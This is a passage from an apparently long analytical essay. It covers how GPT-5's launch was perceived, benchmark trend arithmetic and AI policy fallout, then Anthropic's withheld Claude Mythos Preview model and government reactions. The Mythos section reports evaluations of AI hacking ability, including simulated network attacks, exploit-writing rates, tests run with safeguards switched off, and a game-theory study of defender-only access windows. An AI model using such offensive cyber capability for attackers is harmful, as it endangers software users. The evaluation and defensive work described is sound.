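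Some careful testers were also unimpressed. Wildeford's *GPT-5* cites the mathematician Daniel Litt, who noticed no real improvement in mathematical work, and the forecaster Jesse Richardson, who didn't find the model good at forecasting elections. They judged the size of the improvement about right, since GPT-5 scored 2.5 points higher on Epoch's index than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier. The mistake was to judge the pace of AI progress from a single release.

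Transformer suggested that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by giving o3 the name GPT-5. The name would have helped in comparisons with GPT-4, which o3 beat by 21 points. But o3 scored only 2.4 points more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released 16 days earlier, so anyone who compared o3 with its rivals would still have seen a small step.

### How large the step from GPT-4 was

Epoch AI compared GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3 and found dramatic improvements both times. It subtracted the older model's score from the newer one's on benchmarks that AI researchers often cited in each period. To capture how progress had felt, it looked for tests on which the older model had struggled. This makes large gains likely, because low starting scores leave more room for improvement. Epoch called the approach naive and the choice of tests subjective. On three tests, it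 lacked scores for the original GPT-4 and used later versions instead, so it probably understated GPT-5's gains there.

Using the same tests for GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 can make the latest gain look too small, because scores cannot rise above 100%. New Scientist reported that GPT-5's gain was smaller than GPT-4's on many benchmarks, and its reporter gave Obsolete two examples. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, so GPT-5 could gain at most 14 points. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. GPT-5 gained 26 points to GPT-4's 67, but it was the larger advance when measured by the share of problems failed, which fell threefold with GPT-4, from 100% to 33%, and fivefold with GPT-5, to 6.6%.

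METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has a measure with a much higher ceiling. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time, and finds the task length at which the chance is 50%. That length was nine seconds for GPT-3, about five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch puts the gains at 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

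Obsolete read similar figures as a relative slowdown, while noting that GPT-5 had arrived after a shorter gap. The gap in fact accounts for all of it. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so the average time in which the task length doubled was

$$\frac{34}{\log_2 36}\approx 6.6 \text{ months before GPT-4,}\qquad \frac{29}{\log_2 25}\approx 6.2 \text{ months after it.}$$

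The pace had slightly increased.

These figures can change even when the models don't, because they also depend on METR's tasks and statistics. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger revision of its tasks and testing software. GPT-5's task length rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With these changes, GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 in Epoch's comparison rises from 25-fold to 60-fold or 90-fold, depending on the version of GPT-4. METR (2026) then fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. If GPT-5's figure fell by the full 20%, its gain would still be 48-fold or 72-fold. If GPT-3's figure stayed at nine seconds, GPT-4's gain would fall to between 15-fold and 23-fold, making GPT-5 a much bigger advance than GPT-4. I think both steps were very large, and nobody can say with confidence which was larger.

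METR's tasks may also differ from real work. A week after the launch, Transformer described METR research in which AI agents often wrote working code that people couldn't use as it stood because of poor formatting, missing tests or low general quality. GPT-5's two-hour result may therefore overstate how useful it was. The comparison with GPT-4 is more reliable, since the same tests probably overstated both models' usefulness.

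### The sceptics' argument

Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in the Senate in 2023, made the fullest case that GPT-5 revealed a real limit. He granted that it was "not a terrible model" but argued that it failed in the same ways as its predecessors: it still broke the rules of chess, got wrong how the parts of an object fit together in pictures, and made things up. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it did worse than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier.

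Marcus thought these failures had a common cause. Neural networks do badly on problems that differ from their training data, a weakness known as distribution shift. He had demonstrated it in much smaller networks in 1998, and he cited a new study from Arizona State University that described models' written-out reasoning as a "brittle mirage" once problems moved beyond the training data. If the weakness comes from the method, more data and computing power won't remove it. This would explain why dozens of attempts by rich companies had all produced models of about the same quality. Marcus concluded that after half a trillion dollars of investment, it was time to move on from pure scaling and combine neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world.

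GPT-5 was arguably a poor test of scaling, because OpenAI hadn't scaled up pretraining. The company's experience with GPT-4.5, a much larger model, may explain why. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. So Marcus had some support for the narrow claim that larger pretraining runs were no longer enough by themselves.

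The broader claim that language models were stuck on reasoning has not held up well. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150.0 to 162.5 in the ten months after GPT-5's launch. That is far from a standstill, though it doesn't show how well models handle problems unlike their training data. Companies made these gains largely by adding reasoning to language models. Marcus can fairly say that pure scaling didn't produce the gains, but companies also didn't need to abandon the approach he had declared exhausted.

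### Seven weeks at the top

Marcus also predicted that GPT-5 would stay ahead for no more than a couple of months. On Epoch's index, it led for exactly two months, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. The first rival to pass both was Gemini 3 Pro, in November.

Such short leads had become normal. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. After that, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest of these later leads, by the full version of o1, lasted just over three months.

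A short lead leaves little time for improvement to build up. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. A new leader once a year would therefore be 14 points better than the last. A new leader every seven weeks would be better by only

$$14\times\frac{7}{52}\approx 1.9 \text{ points.}$$

The actual steps were close to this. The median gain across the 17 changes of lead in Epoch's data was 2.0 points, and GPT-5's gain of 2.5 points was the fifth largest. GPT-4 scored about 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so people who remembered that upgrade were hoping for a step about five times as large as GPT-5's.

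A two-point step is also hard to detect. Epoch's 90% range for o3-pro runs from 146.0 to 151.3, more than twice the width of the typical step. Even someone following the index closely can't be sure that a new leader is better than the previous one, but can be sure of the improvement after a year's worth of steps. How large GPT-5's improvement seemed therefore depended heavily on which older model people compared it with.

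| Older model | Release date | GPT-5's advantage in index points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o (last 2024 version) | November 2024 | 20.6 |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | 7.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.1 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 2.5 |

(These are Epoch's scores as of September 2026, which are three to five points higher than the ones Anthropic charted for the same Claude models.)

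Most reviewers compared GPT-5 with models near the bottom of this table. Many free users came from GPT-4o and could have noticed a far larger change, at least when they were routed to the reasoning model. Interconnects expected almost all ChatGPT users to be happy with the upgrade for this reason. It also argued that progress had "felt slowed" because releases were frequent and each step was smaller.

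Competition makes the steps even smaller. Suppose five companies each improve by 14 points a year and release one model a year, with the releases evenly spaced. The public then sees a new leader about every ten weeks, each only 2.8 points better than the last. A company that waits longer between releases can impress its own customers with a bigger upgrade, but the best model available will still improve in small steps because rivals release theirs in the meantime. GPT-4 could amaze people partly because OpenAI had so little competition. *Obsolete* doubts that any company will repeat this unless it automates AI research, and points out that such a company would have a strong incentive to keep its model secret.

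But small steps can't be the whole explanation. The two largest gains in Epoch's data, of 6.6 and 6.0 points, came with the first o1 models in September 2024 and the full version that December, while newspapers were reporting a slowdown. And during GPT-4's year at the top, which many people remember as frighteningly fast, the best public score didn't rise until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. In 2023 people noticed an ability they could try for themselves, whereas few tried the reasoning models of late 2024. Frequent small releases probably made progress harder to notice, but how many people used each model, and what for, seems to have mattered at least as much.

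### What studies of gradual change suggest

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with climate change, which is also easier to see over decades than from one year to the next. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025) reports experiments with 799 people. According to the researchers' own summary, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, some participants saw a chart of winter temperatures in a fictional town, while others saw a chart of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the two trends equally strong.

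People who saw the yes-or-no chart thought that climate change had affected the town more, by 0.4 standard deviations on average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from this group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 61% of the time. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although it was the other group that saw temperatures. In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw the yes-or-no chart were more likely to report a sudden shift and agreed more about when it had happened. The underlying change was gradual in both charts, so the researchers call the sudden shift an illusion.

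A benchmark score resembles the temperature chart, while a question such as whether AI can prove a famous conjecture is more like the frozen lake. If the result also applies to AI, people will notice steady progress more when they hear about it as a list of things AI can now do. But the experiment compared two kinds of chart, not large steps with small ones, so it provides little direct evidence about how often companies should release models.

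People's idea of what is normal also changes. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) studied 2.18 billion tweets that Americans posted between March 2014 and November 2016. It compared how many were about the weather in each county and week with how unusual the temperature was. People commented more on unusual weather, but less if they had experienced similar weather in recent years. They seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier. After more than five years of unusual cold, they no longer found it worth remarking on.

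This can hide a large change completely. If something grows at a steady rate $r$ and people compare it with how it was a time $L$ ago, the change they notice is always

$$rL,$$

no matter how much has changed in total. Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to climate projections and found that, against this moving standard, even severe warming over the 21st century would seem barely different from no warming. In about a quarter of years, the weather would seem colder than usual. Somebody who always compares the newest AI model with the one from seven weeks before would likewise see about two points of progress each time, even after a decade of steady improvement.

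Moore and colleagues also checked whether people had adapted to extreme temperatures or had just stopped commenting on them. They measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. People had got used to the weather without coping with it any better, whereas OpenAI's hope that society adapts through small steps requires people to cope better.

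The comparison with weather is limited because everybody experiences the weather, whereas people choose whether to use AI, and new AI models come with names, launch events and advertising. Neither study tested views of AI. Researchers could test them directly and cheaply by showing two groups the same total improvement, one as 17 releases and the other as two, and asking each how fast AI is advancing. They could also let people use the models, since trying ChatGPT evidently did more to change minds than charts had.

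### Whether the launch weakened AI policy

Transformer warned that GPT-5 might have undone much of what earlier releases had done to prepare policymakers. It expected them to start believing that AI progress was slowing and to feel less urgency about powerful AI. Its main evidence was a post by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, two days after the launch. In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" and called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

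Sacks's argument was mostly about competition rather than speed. He wrote that people who feared a rapid takeoff had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but that five American companies instead kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability. He praised the "strong improvement" in quality and price but added that the situation could change. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also presented his main point as the claim that no single model was about to dominate.

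Close competition is good evidence that no company had a runaway lead in released models, but it gives little information about what each company had kept internal. It is also weak evidence against fast progress, since the index was rising by 14 points a year while the lead changed every few weeks. Sacks could therefore be right about competition and still be too relaxed about what all five companies were building.

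It is harder to show that GPT-5 changed his mind or anyone else's. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that talk of what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure" had already spread in Washington. But most of the policies that people linked to the launch had begun before it.

| Policy | Before 7 August 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | The administration moves to allow them in July | Trump agrees to them in exchange for 15% of sales |
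| California's SB 53 | Passes the Senate 37–0 on 28 May | Passes the Assembly 59–7; governor signs on 29 September |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passes both houses on 12 June | Governor narrows it and signs on 19 December |
| Federal action against state AI laws | A proposed moratorium on state laws fails | Trump signs an order on 11 December |

Obsolete noted that Trump's decision on the H20 came shortly after Sacks's post, but GPT-5 can't have been the original cause because the July reversal came before its launch. Transformer reported the day after the launch that a backlog of licence applications was already delaying H20 shipments. At most, disappointment with GPT-5 made it easier for the administration to continue with the reversal.

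SB 53 became the first American state law on the safety of frontier models. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, sets up a system for reporting serious incidents and protects whistleblowers (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It originated in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of experts for advice (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

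Opposition to the bill grew over the summer. The state Senate passed it without a single vote against in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, but approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to FastDemocracy. The Assembly had amended the bill in the meantime, and an industry group had urged Newsom to oppose it, so the added opposition may not mean that GPT-5 had made senators less worried about AI. Newsom's statement on signing the bill referred to a technology that "rapidly evolves", which suggests he didn't think AI had stalled.

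New York is a better example of regulation being weakened. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that considerably reduced the RAISE Act's reach, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). She did so in December, after months of talk about a slowdown. But the reason she gave was that the bill was too vague about companies' obligations, and its sponsors blamed technology lobbyists who had spent millions fighting it. The narrower law still went further than California's in some respects. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will enforce the rules, according to *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025).

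Trump's December order threatened such laws much more directly. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they judged onerous. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites the burden of complying with 50 sets of rules, alleged ideological bias in state laws and a race with foreign adversaries. It doesn't say that GPT-5 showed AI to be less dangerous than people had feared, as one might expect if that conclusion had motivated it. It describes the country as "in the earliest days of this technological revolution", which is closer to a forecast of rapid progress than of a plateau.

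A false sense of security could have mattered most in Congress, where it would also have been hardest to trace, because unwritten bills leave no drafts to compare. But expectations for legislation were already low. In a Punchbowl News survey that Transformer reported the day after the launch, only 22% of leading lobbyists expected Congress to pass a federal AI framework that year. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported that by September Congress was again discussing a moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters had wanted one before GPT-5 came out, and they would probably have tried again even if the launch had been a great success.

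## Claude Mythos Preview: announcing a model without releasing it

GPT-5 reached every ChatGPT user and left many people thinking that AI had stalled. Eight months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't make it available to the public. The company published the model's test results and a 244-page system card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as Anthropic's first for a model that wasn't commercially available. Anthropic wrote in the card that it was withholding the model because of its large increase in capabilities.

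Anthropic was most worried about the model's hacking ability. In a few weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to less careful developers, and said the company wanted the owners of important software to fix it first.

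An attacker who finds a flaw must also write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this skill concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

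### Who got the model

Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. Its eleven outside partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

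Some of these organisations had been using the model for weeks by then. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) traced what appears to be the fix for the 27-year-old flaw to 25 March, 13 days before the announcement. The defenders' head start was therefore somewhat longer than the public dates suggest.

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted customers to eventually have models just as capable. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block dangerous output, and it intended to test them on a less risky Opus model.

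No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when a model needs extra safeguards or must stay unreleased, but the system card states that the decision did not come from that policy. Some commenters on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* thought the policy had failed to catch a dangerous model, while one suggested that the danger was of a kind the policy doesn't cover. On either reading, another company with the same model and policy could have released it.

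### What outsiders found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

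Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the April release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Two releases earlier, work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. After that first batch, Mozilla had built a system for pointing models at particular files, testing their reports and removing duplicates. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both this system and better models, so the twelvefold increase doesn't measure the model's improvement alone. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, though an attacker would usually need to combine several to take over a computer. Mozilla saw none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

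Epoch AI's outside assessment, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats finding flaws separately from exploiting them. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months.

Anthropic's claim of a leap holds up well for writing exploits, the skill behind its decision not to release the model, but the evidence is weaker for finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was also paying for a huge search, which would have found many flaws even with an older model. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found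 one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### How soon others caught up

Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

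Ten attempts are too few to tell a model that succeeds twice from one that succeeds three times. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large in Mythos Preview's favour would still occur by chance about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulation that no other model had.

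Epoch thinks the early comparisons made the models look closer than they were, because some used the older version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On Epoch's combined measure, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of trend instead of seven. Within weeks, OpenAI had nearly matched Mythos Preview at attacking a simulated network, but probably hadn't matched it at writing exploits.

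Access to the two models also differed. Anthropic restricted the whole model, but anyone could use GPT-5.5, as Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. OpenAI had put strict guardrails against dangerous uses on the public version and offered less restricted versions only to vetted defenders.

Guardrails protect much less once a model's weights are public, because users can remove the guardrails. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. That lag would put the arrival of an open model as capable as Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI cautioned that open models might not match the latest jumps on the same schedule.

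Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, and planned to publish its weights later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that K3 finished the simulated attack once in 10 attempts. It averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's average. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, whereas the best models did so in 20. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. By then four publicly released closed models had also finished the simulated attack, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts with their safeguards switched off.

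### The comparison with GPT-2

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from the public altogether. This isn't quite right. OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 on the first day, and Google had announced Imagen and PaLM without releasing them. But GPT-2 is still the best comparison, because both companies cited the danger of misuse when they announced their models.

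| | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger at the announcement | Sample texts and a list of possible misuses | Thousands of real flaws, some already repaired |
| Public access at first | The smallest version | None |
| Private access | A few research partners | More than 50 organisations, to repair software |
| Time until others came close | 27 weeks to a public copy of similar quality | 23 days to a similar result in one hacking test |

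thezvi considers the evidence the main difference. OpenAI didn't know what GPT-2 would do in the world and acted from general caution, while Anthropic had a specific danger in mind. Outsiders could also check more of Anthropic's case. In 2019 most researchers could only read samples that OpenAI had picked, but in 2026 programmers could examine the repairs to Firefox and OpenBSD.

Private access also achieved more in 2026. OpenAI's partners could study how people react to machine-written propaganda, but they couldn't make readers immune to it. Anthropic's partners could fix software flaws, and those fixes keep working after attackers get a similar model. A delay of a few months therefore helps much more against hacking than against disinformation.

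Only a frontier company could match Mythos Preview, whereas even students could rebuild GPT-2. Others still came close to Mythos Preview much sooner, because OpenAI was already building a comparable model and had customers waiting for it. The number of groups able to copy a model was therefore a poor guide to how long its lead would last.

Both announcements drew attention to their companies, but the muted response to o3 had shown that announcing a model without releasing it doesn't guarantee attention. Anthropic could point to flaws in software that nearly everybody uses, which probably made its claims easier to report than o3's puzzle scores. Two weeks after the announcement, Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) said that debate had "raged" over whether Mythos Preview marked a new era of hacking or was a normal step with good publicity. Because Mythos Preview was both unusually capable and unusually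 restricted, nobody can say how much of the attention came from the restriction.

### Whether withholding was marketing

Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported the accusation by Altman, who ran Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI. Critics had said much the same about OpenAI and GPT-2. Stratechery, which was not a competitor, also sympathised with the cynics in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. It noted that Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, only two months after presenting Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public.

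The forum post *The Myth about Mythos* speculates that the model was only a little better than the last one but needed far more computing power, so Anthropic had to limit access and charge more. On this account, Anthropic emphasized the model's danger because that made a better story than a shortage of chips.

The tests by AISI and Epoch are good evidence against the claim that the model was only slightly better. Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without causing a disaster, but that doesn't show what would have happened if anyone could have used Mythos Preview freely, because GPT-5.5 had guardrails and was weaker at writing exploits. Fable 5 is less awkward for Anthropic than it looks, because the company said in April that it intended to sell such models once it had suitable safeguards. It is fair to ask whether two months was long enough to build good ones.

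The theory that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a public release is harder to rule out. Beyond the free credits, Anthropic set a high price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which fits a model that was expensive to run. Giving away $100 million of usage fits the theory less well, but some 50 organisations would still need far less capacity than the whole public. The forum author offered no figures on Anthropic's capacity. Even if the shortage was real, the model could still be dangerous, and the shortage would mean only that Anthropic gave up less by being cautious than it seemed to.

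Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview is weaker evidence of good intentions than its delay of the first Claude in 2022, which it didn't tell the public about. It announced this decision publicly, as a company that cared only about its image might also have done. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was justified and the extra time for defenders was worth the wait. Firefox's users benefited from the repairs whatever Anthropic's motive was.

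### How long defenders should have the model alone

Anthropic set no date for ending the defenders' exclusive access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to calculate how long such a period should last. In its model, a Stackelberg game, the AI company first commits to a window of $W$ weeks in which only defenders have the new model, and the other players respond. With $W=0$ everyone gets the model at once, and under an embargo nobody gets it.

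A defender and an attacker then compete over the same flaws for 48 weeks. The defender must find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from a repair that the defender has shipped. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model. An exploit does damage every week until all users have installed the repair. The company chooses the $W$ that maximises

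$$U(W)=u(W)-cW,$$

where $u(W)$ is the defender's welfare, which is negative because it mostly consists of damage, and $c$ is the company's weekly cost of waiting.

The attacker has fewer steps, so giving both sides a better model doesn't remove the attacker's advantage. If a step succeeds with probability $p$ each week, it takes $1/p$ weeks on average. An attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week and a 26% chance of writing an exploit for it, so the two steps take

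$$\frac{1}{0.31}+\frac{1}{0.26}\approx 7.1\text{ weeks.}$$

Repeating the calculation for each release policy, with the study's rates for a single flaw, shows why the gap between the two sides matters.

| Policy | Average weeks to an exploit | Average weeks to a shipped repair | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
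| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

In the full game, replacing GPT-4o with Mythos Preview on both sides raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's welfare, from −13.79 to −13.22. One unit of welfare is the damage an exploit does in a week when nobody has installed the patch. When only the defender switched from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, its welfare improved to −9.47.

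Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best window for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks when attackers and defenders compete over two flaws. This window improves welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate release, more than 90% of what defenders would gain if attackers never got the new model. The attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.27.

The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates at random 150 times in a game with one flaw, and a head start was the best policy in 95% of cases. But the median window was 12 weeks, with most results between nine and 15. Going from one flaw to two therefore doubles the window, and real software has far more than two. The window also shrinks as the penalty for waiting grows. The researchers had no data on that penalty, so they picked a value at which the best window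 was neither zero nor the full period. A head start stayed best across the range of penalties they examined.

The 95% also understates the uncertainty, because nobody measured the success rates. Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results to GPT-5.1 and had it estimate the rates while playing five security experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The random variation reflects how much the five disagreed. Since the same model played all of them, they could easily share a mistake. One that overstated attackers' gains would favour a head start in almost every draw.

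In Landolt and colleagues' game, the speed of writing and testing repairs affected the outcome more than any of the attacker's abilities did. Mozilla's experience supports this, because it needed more than 100 people to contribute code to its repairs, and many smaller organisations with access to the same model couldn't have done that. The game has only one defender, who always has the new model during the window, so it leaves out everyone Anthropic didn't invite.

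It also leaves out public perception and rival companies. An announcement may frighten software owners into installing repairs faster, but attackers and competitors also learn from it what is possible. Rivals matter more to the length of the window, because if one gives attackers an equally good model after $R$ weeks, the defenders' lead lasts only for the shorter of $W$ and $R$. With a 24-week window and a rival in week four, defenders would get four weeks of protection, and Anthropic would hold its model back for another 20 weeks without helping them.

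GPT-5.5 didn't end the head start this completely, because it was weaker at writing exploits and its guardrails hindered attackers. If guardrails work, a company can sell a model without giving attackers its full abilities, so a long delay may be unnecessary. Landolt and colleagues leave guardrails for future research, but Anthropic came to rely on them. On 6 October, 26 weeks after the announcement, it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, in which security teams could apply to use its newest models with fewer restrictions.

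## What governments did after Mythos and Fable

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would leave American companies largely free to get ahead of their Chinese rivals. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 18 days later. By mid-June the administration had told its agencies to design a way to test frontier models before release, and had forced Anthropic to take two models offline.

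| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March | White House publishes its light-touch framework |
| Late March | David Sacks steps down as the president's AI adviser |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 10 April | Treasury and the Federal Reserve warn finance leaders |
| 17 April | Officials meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| 5 May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to government tests before release |
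| 21 May | President Trump calls off the signing of an order on AI testing |
| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Export controls lead Anthropic to disable both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls; Fable 5 returns the next day |

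### From a warning to bankers to a draft order

The first officials to react publicly worked in finance. Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* Even CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, couldn't use the model then. By early May, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

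Because Anthropic had restricted the model, officials could argue about who else should get it, which they could not have done after a public release. The White House opposed a plan to expand access from roughly 50 organisations to 120. It cited security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described this as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model.

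On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an order that would require companies to prove future models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. Officials then negotiated a milder draft, under which companies could volunteer their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release.

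Trump called off the signing on 21 May, when some of the executives he had invited were already travelling to Washington. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all lobbied him by phone. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary tests would work like licences, and that a later president could easily make them compulsory. Musk and Zuckerberg ran companies developing competing models, but competition doesn't explain every company's position, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the draft.

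The Washington Times (2026) reported that the industry worried a long window would delay products, or stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that ran their own tests. The worry about delays was reasonable, because the median model to lead Epoch AI's index had kept its lead for about seven weeks. A company that waited 90 days might lose the lead before it sold anything. To give the government the full 90 days with Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to hand it over on 7 January, four weeks before it released the previous model, Opus 4.6.

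### What the June order requires

Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive change from the May version, a cut in the early access period from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with both the shorter period and the voluntary framework, citing a source familiar with the talks. The May draft was already voluntary, so if Sacks won that point, he must have won it before that draft.

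The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* imposes duties on government agencies but none on AI companies.

| Subject | What agencies must do | What AI companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Government networks | Strengthen their defences, starting within 30 days | Nothing |
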